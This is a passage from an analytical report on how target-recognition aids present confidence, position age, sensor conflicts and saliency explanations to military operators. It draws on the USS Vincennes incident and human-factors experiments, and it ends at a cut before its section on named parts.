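Even a detailed record of the system's accuracy can't show an operator which of two trucks seen in the same weather is more likely to have been identified correctly. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether showing a system's confidence case by case helps. Thirty instructor pilots flew a simulator with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised how to respond. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence, updated as they flew. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

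The last finding may not carry over to weapons. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice feels the aircraft get worse and can try something else, but an operator who approves the wrong target usually finds out only after the impact, if at all.

An example shows how much the extra information could help in principle. Suppose an operator's own view of the scene gives a d' of 1.5, an aid has a d' of 2, half the scenes contain a target, and the two make their errors independently. Alone, the operator would be right 77% of the time and the aid 84%. If the aid gives only "target" or "no target", an operator who combines this perfectly with what they see reaches 87%. If the aid also gives its exact degree of evidence, the best possible combination has a d' of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, and the operator reaches 89%.

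So even for an ideal operator, most of the benefit comes from the system's answer alone, and showing its confidence removes about one in six of the remaining errors. The gain would be smaller if the operator and the software worked from the same blurred image and the same details caused both to make mistakes. Real operators do worse than the ideal. McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, which compares people's performance with mathematical models of this kind, notes that users tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help.

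All of this assumes that the confidence is truthful.

### Checking scores against results

To measure calibration, engineers collect detections whose true identity they know, sort them into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that were correct. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 detections:

| Score range | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
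| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and gives each bin a weight according to its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. For the table this gives 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.105. The detector is overconfident by about ten percentage points on average. The most dangerous row is the last one, because an operator will hardly question a 0.96, and one in seven of these detections is wrong.

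An object detector needs a slightly different version because it has to place a box as well as name a class. Engineers typically count a detection as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the real object enough. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues give the formula for detection ECE in *Multi-Domain Calibration Framework for SAR-XAI*, a paper on search-and-rescue robots. It is the same sum with accuracy replaced by precision, the share of detections in the bin that are correct. The printed formula does not account for missed objects, although they describe the measure as doing so. A truck that the detector misses has no box and no score, so it falls into no bin, and a detector that misses half the trucks on the road could still have a detection ECE of zero.

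Low calibration error has other limits. If 2% of the objects on a road are military trucks, software that gives every object a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but useless. Averaging can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose detections with a score of 0.90 are right 98% of the time on open roads and 82% of the time under trees. If half come from each setting, the bin appears perfectly calibrated, but an operator watching the trees gets nearly twice as many false detections as the score implies. Engineers therefore have to measure calibration separately for the conditions that matter, and they face the same shortage of test images as they do with the record.

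### Correcting the scores

Engineers can correct overconfidence without retraining the detector. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a number T before the software converts them into shares. Engineers choose the T that makes the scores best fit the results on a set of images not used in training.

With T = 2, the earlier raw scores of 2.0 for "military truck", 1.5 for "bus" and 0 for "car" become 1.0, 0.75 and 0. The shares change from 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 to 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17. The truck still comes first, because dividing every score by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. The correction therefore lowers the software's confidence in the truck label but doesn't make it any better at telling trucks from buses.

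Recalibrating the scores can also remove marks from the display. If the display hides everything scored below 0.5, this truck disappears when its score drops from 0.57 to 0.47. Whoever recalibrates the scores has to reset the threshold too, or the operator will see fewer marks even though the scene hasn't changed.

Recalibration requires knowing which detections were correct, and checking them takes a lot of work. Argüello Ron and colleagues avoided this work by taking the answers from the image file names. In their set of synthetic images, for instance, they counted every third frame as a positive case. Temperature scaling cut their average detection ECE from 0.927 to 0.136, which means the scores came to match the file-name labels more closely. Nobody can infer from this how often a detection with a score of 0.9 is a real person in the rubble. A force that buys a "calibrated" detector needs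 to ask who checked the detections and against what.

### Scores for unfamiliar objects

A system calibrated on one set of images may not be calibrated on another. Moore (2023), in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, warns that rapidly changing environments and objects on the battlefield can make deployed models' predictions uncertain. If the confidence scores drop, the operator at least gets a warning, so a wrong label with a high score is more dangerous.

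The formula that turns raw scores into shares makes this possible. The combine harvester is not on the classifier's list, but its size, wheels and hot engine may earn it raw scores of 4 for "military truck", 1 for "bus" and 0 for "car". The share for "military truck" is then 0.94. Subtracting 10 from every score gives −6, −9 and −10 but leaves the shares unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between the scores. A share of 0.94 therefore means that "military truck" fits much better than "bus" or "car", even if none of the three fits well.

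Temperature scaling does not solve this. An engineer who chooses T using pictures of trucks, buses and cars learns how much to lower the scores for those vehicles. The system then applies the same T to the harvester, whose score may need to be lowered more.

Software can also look for signs that an object is unfamiliar by checking how high the raw scores are before the formula discards that information, comparing the answers of several separately trained networks, or measuring how far the object lies from the training examples. If the object looks too strange, the display can show "unknown" or add a warning. Each method needs its own threshold, and the same trade-off applies. With a strict threshold, the software labels many ordinary trucks as unknown when they are muddy or half hidden, and with a loose one it labels the harvester a truck.

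*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) distinguishes this kind of doubt, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from other kinds. It suggests either rejecting such labels automatically or showing the operator how doubtful they are. Only automatic rejection is useful for a weapon that attacks without approval, because nobody will be there to see how doubtful a label is.

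### What an 87% probability leaves out

Puscas discusses proposals to show the operator something like an "87% probability that X is a legitimate target" to increase trust. She doubts this would help, because the operator would still have to decide whether 87% is enough to attack and would not know what the remaining 13% stands for. She also asks whether the screen should present the result as 87% certainty or 13% uncertainty.

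The claim is too broad, because a classifier recognises types of object, not legitimate targets. The 87% should refer only to the label "military truck". If engineers have calibrated the score properly on a test set in which half the objects were military trucks, then 87 of every 100 objects with this score in that set were military trucks.

Now the operator uses the detector on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a military truck. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a score of 0.87 corresponds to odds of 0.87/0.13, or 6.69 to 1. In the test set, the odds before looking at any image were even, so the image multiplied them by 6.69. On this road the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 6.69 gives 6.69 × 1/99 = 0.068, which corresponds to a probability of about 6% that the vehicle is a military truck.

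Suppose 87 of every 1,000 military trucks get this score, and so do 13 of every 1,000 other vehicles. Among 1,000 trucks and 1,000 other vehicles, 100 objects get the score, and 87 of them are trucks. Among 1,000 trucks and 99,000 other vehicles, 87 trucks still get it, but so do 1,287 other vehicles. Each type of vehicle gets the score at the same rate as in the test, but there are now far more other vehicles.

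| Share of military trucks among the objects | Probability that an object scored 0.87 is one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 87% |
| 1 in 5 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |

The original score would have to be about 0.998 for the probability to reach 87% on the one-in-a-hundred road. A screen that rounds to two decimals would show that score as 1.00.

The calculation assumes that only the mix of vehicles has changed, and that trucks and other vehicles look as they did in the test. The true figure is lower still if the road carries many buses and the detector confuses buses with trucks, and higher if most of the traffic is motorcycles.

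To use the 0.87, the operator would therefore need to know several things that a bare percentage leaves out: what class the score refers to, how common that class is here, which conditions the engineers calibrated it in, and what the object most likely is if the label is wrong. A display could put this in a few lines:

- Possible military truck. About 6 in 100 objects with this score are military trucks, if 1 vehicle in 100 on this road is one.
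- Most likely alternative: bus.
- Calibrated in daylight on dry roads. No tests in snow.

The weak part of this calculation is the estimate of how common military trucks are. If the true share is between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50, the probability is between about 3% and 12%. Intelligence officers may not know the share even that precisely, and it can change within an hour when a convoy arrives. A display can show the range of probabilities, or let the operator change the assumed share and see how the result changes. Either is better than showing an exact 6% without the estimate behind it.

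The operator also has to know whether the displayed probability already accounts for the local share of military trucks. If it does, as with the 6% figure, an operator who lowers it further because military trucks are rare in the area counts the same fact twice. The more dangerous mistake is to assume that an uncorrected 87% has already been adjusted, because the operator then overestimates the chance that the truck is military.

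The expectations that operators bring from a briefing may influence their judgement before any number appears on the screen. In one of the experiments that Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village after reading a description that either mentioned a general threat or did not. Those expecting a threat were more likely to report enemies. They were also more likely to mistake friends or neutral people for enemies, though this effect was weak.

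A better display cannot settle Puscas's question of whether 87% is enough. Even if the 87% is accurate, 13 of every 100 attacks at that score would strike something other than a military truck. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those 13 things are, how urgent the attack is and whether the operator could wait for a better look.

### Numbers, words and fading icons

According to a review by DST Group, the Australian defence research agency, the designers of most visualisation techniques assumed that the data contain no uncertainty. Adding information about uncertainty afterwards is awkward because a target display has little free space and most of its visual effects already mean something.

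A number is compact and exact, but an operator may treat 0.87 and 0.84 as different when the calibration data do not support the distinction. Words such as "probable" avoid this false precision, but unless the force defines "probable", one operator may understand it as 60% and another as 90%. Gardony and colleagues cite research showing that people, especially those less comfortable with numbers, understand frequencies such as "1 out of 10" better than percentages. They also report that even experts frequently misread simple error bars.

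A display can instead show uncertainty by changing the symbol itself. Finger and Bisantz, in *Utilizing Graphical Formats to Convey Uncertainty in a Decision-Making Task* (2002), blurred the icons of radar contacts according to how uncertain it was whether a contact was hostile or friendly. People could put the blurred icons in the right order. In a second experiment, where people had to decide which contacts were hostile, those who saw only blurred icons did as well as or better than those who also saw the numerical probabilities, depending on the measure.

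The Canadian project on the rifle-mounted aid reached a compatible result. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, who later published the work as *Beyond Identity* (2011), compared two graphics, one that became fainter and more broken as reliability fell and one that showed reliability as a proportion. Each appeared either as part of the aid's answer or separately from it. According to Bryant, participants distinguished targets better with the graphic that broke up, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability was part of the answer. A likely reason is that a person under pressure reads the answer and may never look at a separate indicator.

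Finger and Bisantz used blur to show doubt about one contact, while the Canadian experiment used it to show how reliable the aid's answers were. An operator could easily confuse the two if both appeared on one screen. Designers may also fade a symbol because its data are old. A faint diamond could then mean either a contact that may be a truck or one that was certainly a truck a minute ago, and these call for different responses.

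Gardony and colleagues tested a bar and a row of dots with 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29. In virtual reality, a figure in uniform walked toward the participant from 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. The pattern was sometimes clear and sometimes a mixture of the two sides' patterns. Each participant used three displays: a plain box around the figure, a box with a bar that filled up as the estimated threat rose, and a box with ten dots that did the same. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

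There was little sign that either display changed the overall error rate, although the researchers had expected both to reduce errors and the dots to work best. The soldiers' caution did change. With the plain box and clear camouflage, they were careful about calling anyone an enemy. When the figure started far away, 18% of their "enemy" answers and 38% of their "friendly" answers were wrong. With the dots, they lost that caution, and the error rates were 33% and 37%.

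Gardony and colleagues interpret this as soldiers trusting the display more when the target was hard to see. If so, the soldiers relied on the estimate when it was least accurate. But the evidence is weak. The ranges of plausible values for the 18% and the 33% overlap, so the size of the change is uncertain. For the bar, the paper gives an error rate of 39% for "enemy" answers but a plausible range of 1% to 22%, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. A programming error also delayed the distant figures by about a second, which made the response times unusable.

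The scale's design may have contributed. It ran from certainly friendly to certainly enemy, so a half-filled bar meant that the software could not classify the target as either, but a soldier glancing at it could read it as a moderate threat. Showing the likely side and the degree of doubt separately would avoid this but would require a second symbol.

A more recent paper, *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025), compares two ways for the Tactical Awareness Kit, a digital map for military units, to show how sure target-recognition software is about an object's identity. One always showed the probabilities in a text label beside each object. The other showed a dot, and users had to move the pointer over it to read the probabilities. The researchers paused a simulated battle at decision points and tested what the users knew. The labels gave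 the best situation awareness and ensured that users read all the relevant probabilities, since they could do so without hovering.

This result is sensible, but the sample was small and the test covered only two designs. The original paper is in the 2025 proceedings of a West Point capstone conference. Students take part in this conference, according to the U.S. Military Academy's *2026 GDRKMCC Program* (2026), so the test is probably a student project. The test also doesn't show how well labels work when fifty objects crowd the map and the labels start to cover them.

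A label can show what else the object might be, which a blur or a bar cannot. An operator who sees "military truck 57, bus 35" knows to look for windows along the side. Listing the alternatives also partly answers Puscas's question about the remainder, because the operator needs to be far more cautious if the remainder is made up of buses than if it is made up of other military vehicles. None of these experiments compared ranked alternatives with a single score, so their advantage is plausible but untested. Ranked alternatives also share the weakness of the formula behind them. For the harvester, the list would read "military truck 94, bus 5", and both entries would be wrong.

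The "unknown" label is meant for this case, but operators can misread it. On the rifle-mounted aid, "unknown" meant only that no transponder had replied, yet a soldier expecting enemies could easily take it to mean "enemy". A target display has the same problem if "unknown" appears in a colour or shape that operators associate with threats. The label also has to change what the weapon does. If a supervised weapon keeps treating the object as a target while the screen shows "unknown", the operator has to notice the label and intervene in time to prevent the attack.

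## Keeping the displayed information accurate and current

Even when a detector correctly recognises a truck and assigns a well-calibrated confidence score, the operator may aim at an empty stretch of road or another vehicle if the truck's symbol is out of date, is in the wrong place, or has jumped to a different object. The confidence score does not reflect these errors because it covers only the classification.

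### Old positions

If a symbol is 10 seconds old, a truck driving at 10 metres per second may be 100 metres from the position shown, or somewhat closer if it has slowed or turned.

Several steps add to the delay. Software might take one second to process an image, and the radio link might add another two. If the display redraws its symbols only every seven seconds, the data are three seconds old just after an update and ten seconds old just before the next, but the symbols look the same throughout.

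An age stamp, such as "10 s" beside the symbol, reveals the delay but leaves the operator to work out how far the truck could have gone. A growing error circle does that calculation. If the original position was accurate to within r0 and the truck cannot exceed a speed v, then after t seconds it must be inside a circle of radius

r = r0 + v × t

If r0 is 20 metres and v is 10 metres per second, the radius is 120 metres after ten seconds and 620 metres after a minute. At 120 metres, the circle covers 36 times its original area, so it is much more likely to include a house or another vehicle. The value of v must be the truck's top speed. If the truck was moving at 10 metres per second but could reach 20, a circle based on 10 may not contain it.

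Software can instead move the symbol forward along the truck's expected path. This works well while the truck drives straight. If the truck turned back just after the last measurement, it is now 100 metres behind its old position and 200 metres from the predicted one, so the prediction has doubled the error. A predicted position therefore also needs a circle, and it must look different from a measured one.

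### Errors in a fresh position

A recent position can still be wrong. If a drone 1,000 metres above flat ground points its camera at a truck 20 degrees below the horizontal, the truck's distance along the ground is 1,000 / tan 20°, or about 2,750 metres. If the drone measures the angle as 19.5 degrees, the software places the truck 76 metres too far away. A sideways error of half a degree moves the calculated position only 24 metres. The area of uncertainty is therefore a long ellipse pointing away from the drone, which a circle represents poorly. In hilly terrain, if the truck stands 50 metres higher than the software assumes, its calculated position is off by another 137 metres.

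If software makes an error when it converts a truck's position in the video image into map coordinates, a weapon that flies to those coordinates will miss the truck. An operator won't find the error by checking the box drawn around the truck against the video, because the box and the truck come from the same image.

### Labels that move to another object

A tracker can also transfer a label to the wrong vehicle, even when the detector has made no mistake. Suppose the tracker predicts that a military truck will be 100 metres further along the road at the next update. The truck brakes and travels only 70 metres, while a bus pulls out at the 95-metre point. A simple tracker picks the detection nearest to its prediction, so the bus gets the label "military truck", along with any score the display has kept from earlier images.

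The risk of matching a track to the wrong object grows with the time between updates, because more objects can reach the predicted position. A symbol's position and identification can also be updated at different times, so the position may be one second old while the identification is a minute old. If the display shows only the time of the last position update, the identification looks just as recent.

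### Merged reports that conflict

Many displays combine reports from several sensors into one symbol. Suppose a drone places a vehicle at the start of a road and a ground radar places it 200 metres along, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 metres. The usual method averages the two positions, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. Here the weights are equal, so the symbol appears at 100 metres, where neither sensor found anything. The method also calculates a smaller error than either sensor had alone:

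1 / √(1/10² + 1/10²) = 7.1 metres

The formula assumes that both sensors measured the same object and that neither has a fault. Software can check this by dividing the 200-metre gap by √(10² + 10²), the typical difference between two such measurements. The result is about 14, and measurement error alone would rarely produce anything above 3. The sensors have probably detected two different vehicles, or one sensor is faulty, so the display should show both positions.

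Software can also count one report twice. If two headquarters pass on the same patrol's sighting, the software may treat it as two independent sightings, which makes the symbol on the display look confirmed.

### What the screens on USS Vincennes showed

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with two missiles seven minutes after it took off from Bandar Abbas, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The official US inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), reconstructed those seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

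The ship's combat system, Aegis, had four large screens that showed ships and aircraft as symbols with labels of up to 24 characters. These screens could not show altitude in real time. A small read-out at each operator's console showed altitude as a number, but only for the track the operator had selected.

The airliner's symbol soon carried the label "F-14", a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The label came from a radio identification device, which queries aircraft transponders and receives codes in reply. Civilian aircraft reply in Mode III, while military aircraft can also reply in Mode II. Early in the flight, an operator received a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His device accepted replies only from a set range of distances, which he had to adjust by hand to follow the aircraft. If he left it set to the airport, which airliners and fighters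 shared, he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system recorded only a Mode III code from the airliner.

A crew member added the label "F-14" at about 06:50 Greenwich time, and the captain fired about four minutes later. The aircraft's position had kept updating, but the evidence for the label was a single reply. Another operator repeated the query and received only a Mode III reply. The label did not show where the identification came from or how old it was.

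One large screen also showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the airway was 20 nautical miles wide. The captain found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre. A band of the correct width would have shown that the aircraft was well inside the airway.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The tapes show a steady climb, but several crew members remembered a descent:

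| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's data (feet) | Altitudes crew members recalled (feet) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 and 7,700 |
| 10, at missile launch | 12,950 | 10,000 and 7,800 |

In the ship's data for the last minute, the aircraft was at 7,800 feet only after the missiles had hit it, so some of the crew may have been remembering the falling wreckage. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the captain heard before he fired that the aircraft was descending. The mistake also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor.

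In *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, Cox (2018) blames a change of track number. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. In this account, when the captain asked about 4474, the crew correctly told him that it was descending at 450 knots, but they were describing the jet.

Fogarty's published timeline, which has many deletions, does not contain this exchange. It does record that one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when it was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. One crew member later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, although its real speed was about 380. The similarity between the remembered speed and that of track 4474 supports Cox's explanation. But the system dropped the track forty seconds later, so the track is an unlikely source for the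 reports of descent in the last half-minute.

### How far the display was to blame

The investigation does not support Puscas's view that a complicated presentation misled the crew about the altitude. The ship's system recorded the airliner's altitude as rising, and General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, concluded that the sailor who called out the descent could not have been reading it from his console. A psychiatrist and a physiologist examined how stress might have affected the crew. Crist cited their idea of "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way misperceive information that does not fit.

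The testimony suggests that the crew trusted each other more than they trusted Aegis, although Puscas also blames overconfidence in the system. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the reports of descent without checking them. He said that data meant nothing to him at that moment because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. Fogarty suggests that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's information.

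Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the crew had misread the radar data, but the display's design also made that data harder to use. The read-out showed the aircraft's current altitude but not whether it was climbing, so an operator had to remember an earlier number and compare. The captain had set his own screen to show the gunboats and learned about the aircraft by voice. Crowe thought Aegis had worked as designed, yet he recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He also wanted the display to separate crucial information from the rest.

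The investigators could not recover the console actions of the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer, so nobody can establish exactly what they saw. Crist criticised the adviser because a glance at his console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but that depends on which track he had selected.

It is also uncertain whether a better display would have saved the airliner. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Crowe also pointed out that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought the crew would probably have acted the same way. The display contributed to the false picture, but the evidence does not show that it alone caused the attack.

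### An infantry map that runs ten seconds late

The Vincennes case cannot show the effect of old data on its own, because too much else went wrong. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) reports two experiments that tested this effect directly with staff of a Canadian defence laboratory, students and other volunteers.

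In the first, 24 people guarded a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures came into view one at a time, and the participants had to shoot only the enemies. They worked without an aid, with a rifle-mounted device that lit up blue for a friend, and with a hand-held map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots moving in real time. With either aid, people shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends than without one. The two aids did not differ significantly on these measures.

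The second experiment used only the map. Another 24 people completed four blocks of trials, but Bryant and Smith excluded one for poor performance. The map ran in real time in the first and last blocks and 10 seconds late in the middle two. Participants learned of the delay only before the third block.

| Measure | Effect of the delay | F(3,63) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enemies shot | No significant change, above 90% throughout | 2.60 |
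| Friends shot | Significant increase | 9.89 |
| Sensitivity (d') | No significant change | 1.97 |
| Readiness to shoot | Significant increase | 8.65 |

F measures the differences between the blocks relative to chance variation, and a value above about 2.75 is significant here at the usual 5% level. Bryant and Smith plot the average error rates but don't give the values. The increase in friends shot was statistically significant in every comparison between a late block and a real-time one (p = 0.001 or less). Knowing about the delay made no detectable difference (p = 0.82).

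The sensitivity result calls for caution because sensitivity must fall if people shoot the same share of enemies but a larger share of friends. For example, if they shoot 95% of enemies and the share of friends they shoot rises from 5% to 20%, d' drops from 3.3 to 2.5. Individual scores may have varied too much for the test to detect a drop of that size.

The errors probably arose because a friend was standing where the map showed no dot. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.5 metres per second covers only 15 metres in ten seconds, so even a small position error may matter when a soldier has to match a dot to a person. A soldier who is told about the delay still cannot tell from the map where the friend is now.

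The order of the blocks weakens the finding about the warning, because everyone had already used the late map once and may have noticed the delay. Tiredness probably did not cause the errors, since performance recovered in the last block. Every block in the second experiment also included an aid, so the experiment cannot show whether a late map is worse than no map. The instructions stressed that the enemies were planning to attack an orphanage, which may have made people quicker to shoot.

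Bryant and Smith chose a ten-second delay partly because earlier military exercises had treated it as a target for timely updates, but they report that real systems for tracking friendly forces typically lag by several minutes. In three minutes, a walking soldier covers 270 metres, and a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres. After that long, even an accurate satellite position is of little use to a nearby soldier.

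### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The warned block is the closest these experiments come to testing a time stamp, and its result is discouraging. A time stamp would give operators more information than a general warning, because it could show that one dot is two seconds old and another is forty, but it would not show where either soldier had gone. A circle that grows as the position ages would mark the area where a friend might be, but Bryant and Smith did not test one. The circle could become so large that operators ignored it, so a trial should measure whether they stop shooting at friends inside it.

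Bryant reports that a fading graphic helped people distinguish targets in Canadian research on rifle-mounted aids, but the fading showed how reliable the aid was, not how old a position was.

Source labels would address the fault behind the F-14 identification. The Aegis screens had only 24 characters available, but "F-14? 1 REPLY AT 0650Z" would have fit. This label would have shown that the identification depended on one reply and was several minutes old. The argument for source labels comes from the accident, and neither of the infantry experiments tested them.

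An operator who can see the raw image can notice that a label has moved from a truck to a bus, provided the image is sharp enough and as recent as the symbol. The crew of the Vincennes had no comparable image. Their radar could not show the aircraft's size, and they could not identify it by sight. A clear image also helps only if the operator knows what to look for. In another simulation that Bryant summarises, people tended to shoot more friends when a friend might have a conspicuous feature normally associated with enemies.

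A display could also show when sensors disagree, but designers have to decide how much disagreement matters. The Vincennes's radar put the airliner at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit, and the airliner's transponder had reported 12,900 feet three seconds earlier, but both showed it climbing. A warning about every such difference would distract the crew from the serious conflict between the single Mode II reply and the steady Mode III code.

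Disagreement between people is harder to display. One officer on Vincennes stood up and said the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the label remained "F-14". The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, had also judged the aircraft civilian. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed Vincennes, the more advanced ship, had better information.

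## How an explanation of a detection is computed

A symbol can be current, correctly placed and well calibrated without showing why the software labelled a vehicle a military truck. Software can explain the label with a coloured overlay, a list of parts, a set of similar pictures, a comparison with another class, or a sentence. It normally computes the explanation in a separate step after the detection, so the explanation can be wrong even when the label is right.

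### Hiding parts of the image

The most common kind of explanation is a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most influenced an output. One way to make one is to hide parts of the image and see whether the detection changes. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, which does this for object detectors. D-RISE needs only the image, the detection and a working copy of the detector, so a force can use it even if the manufacturer keeps the detector's design secret.

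1. The software makes 5,000 random masks. For each one it fills a 16 × 16 grid so that every cell has an even chance of being visible or hidden, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and shifts it by a random amount.
2. It lays each mask over the image and runs the detector again.
3. It compares all the candidate detections in the masked image with the original detection and records the score of the closest match.
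4. It multiplies each mask by its score and adds the masks together.

The score in step 3 is a product of three numbers:

score = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

Box overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors of class probabilities, and it runs from 0 to 1. Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind, and D-RISE omits it for detectors that do not produce one. A low value for any of these makes the whole score low.

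Suppose the original detection is "military truck". Under one mask, the closest candidate has a box overlap of 0.8, an objectness of 0.9 and class shares of 0.57 for truck, 0.35 for bus and 0.08 for car. The class similarity is 0.57 / √(0.57² + 0.35² + 0.08²) = 0.85, and the score is 0.61. Under another mask, which hides the cargo bed, the overlap falls to 0.5, the objectness to 0.6 and the class shares become 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, so the score is 0.08. The first mask therefore counts about seven times as much in the final sum.

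To illustrate the sum, suppose an image has only three regions, the cab, the cargo bed and the road, and the software tries all eight combinations of visible and hidden regions. The score is 0.9 when the cab and bed are both visible, 0.6 with the bed alone, 0.2 with the cab alone and 0 with neither. Showing or hiding the road does not change the score.

| Region | Scores of the four masks that show it | Sum |
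| --- | --- | --- |
| Cargo bed | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Cab | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Road | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 1.7 |

The road gets 1.7 although it has no influence, because it often appears in the same masks as the truck. Only the differences between the sums are meaningful, so display software usually rescales them so that the lowest is blue and the highest is red. Rescaling hides how much the regions mattered. Sums of 1.83, 1.75 and 1.70 would produce the same colours, even though hiding any part of the truck would barely affect the detection. A scale beside the map would show the difference.

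D-RISE can reveal that a detector relies on an irrelevant feature. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector on pictures with a coloured dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box. When they moved the dot, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant on empty background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. A military detector could similarly come to rely on features of a test range if all its training pictures of enemy trucks were taken there.

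D-RISE can also explain a missed detection. An engineer enters the box and class of an object the detector missed, and the method maps the image regions that support that detection. In one picture with an undetected backpack, the map highlighted the straps. The detector had responded to them but lost the backpack at a later stage, perhaps when it deleted overlapping boxes. This helps reviewers, who know what the detector missed, more than it helps an operator.

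LIME, an older method, divides the image into patches of similar colour, replaces random patches with a neutral colour, and fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight. According to *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), which compares such methods for industrial use, LIME mainly explains the class and cannot explain the position of the box. The patches may also be a problem in infrared, because one patch may include both a truck and the road if the truck is twelve pixels long and nearly as warm as the road.

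### Faster maps from inside the network

Gradient methods avoid the repeated runs. They calculate how much the class score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Neural networks learn by the same kind of calculation, so a map takes only one run forward through the network and one backward.

Grad-CAM, the best-known method of this type, works on a late layer of the network, which consists of coarse grids that each respond to a different pattern. With A_k for grid k and a_k for the average gradient of the class score over that grid, the map is

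map = max(0, Σ a_k A_k)

The operator sees a soft patch of colour, because the software has to stretch a small grid over the whole image.

These methods need access to the network's internals, and they explain one number at a time, such as the class score or the position of the box's left edge. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the detector YOLOv3, it highlighted all the objects of similar classes instead of only the one being explained. In a convoy, the explanation for one truck could therefore cover every truck. Plain gradients can also make even the most important region appear irrelevant when the score is already close to its maximum, because a small change to any pixel then hardly affects the score.

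| Method | Runs needed per image | Needs the network's internals | What it explains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | One forward, one backward | Yes | One output number at a time |
| LIME | Hundreds or thousands | No | Mainly the class |
| D-RISE | About 5,000 | No | Class and box together |

On a V100, a data-centre graphics processor, the 5,000 runs took about 70 seconds with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. The map would correctly explain an image more than a minute old, but the operator could mistake it for an explanation of the current image.

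Newer processors are faster, but a small drone has less computing power than a data centre and needs what it has for detection. At YOLOv3's 14 milliseconds per run, a display that must respond within a fifth of a second has time for 14 masks. The random error in the map shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so a map made with 50 masks would be ten times as noisy as one made with 5,000. However, D-RISE reuses the same runs for every detection in the image. D-RISE is practical for testing before a mission, for review afterwards, and perhaps for a parked vehicle that an operator can watch for several minutes.

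A third approach is to train a second network that draws the map directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) present such a network in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. It runs alongside the original network without altering its predictions, and they consider it fast enough for live use, but they tested it on image classifiers. If the second network was not trained on a type of object, such as combine harvesters, its map of one may be as unreliable as the detector's label.

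### Named parts

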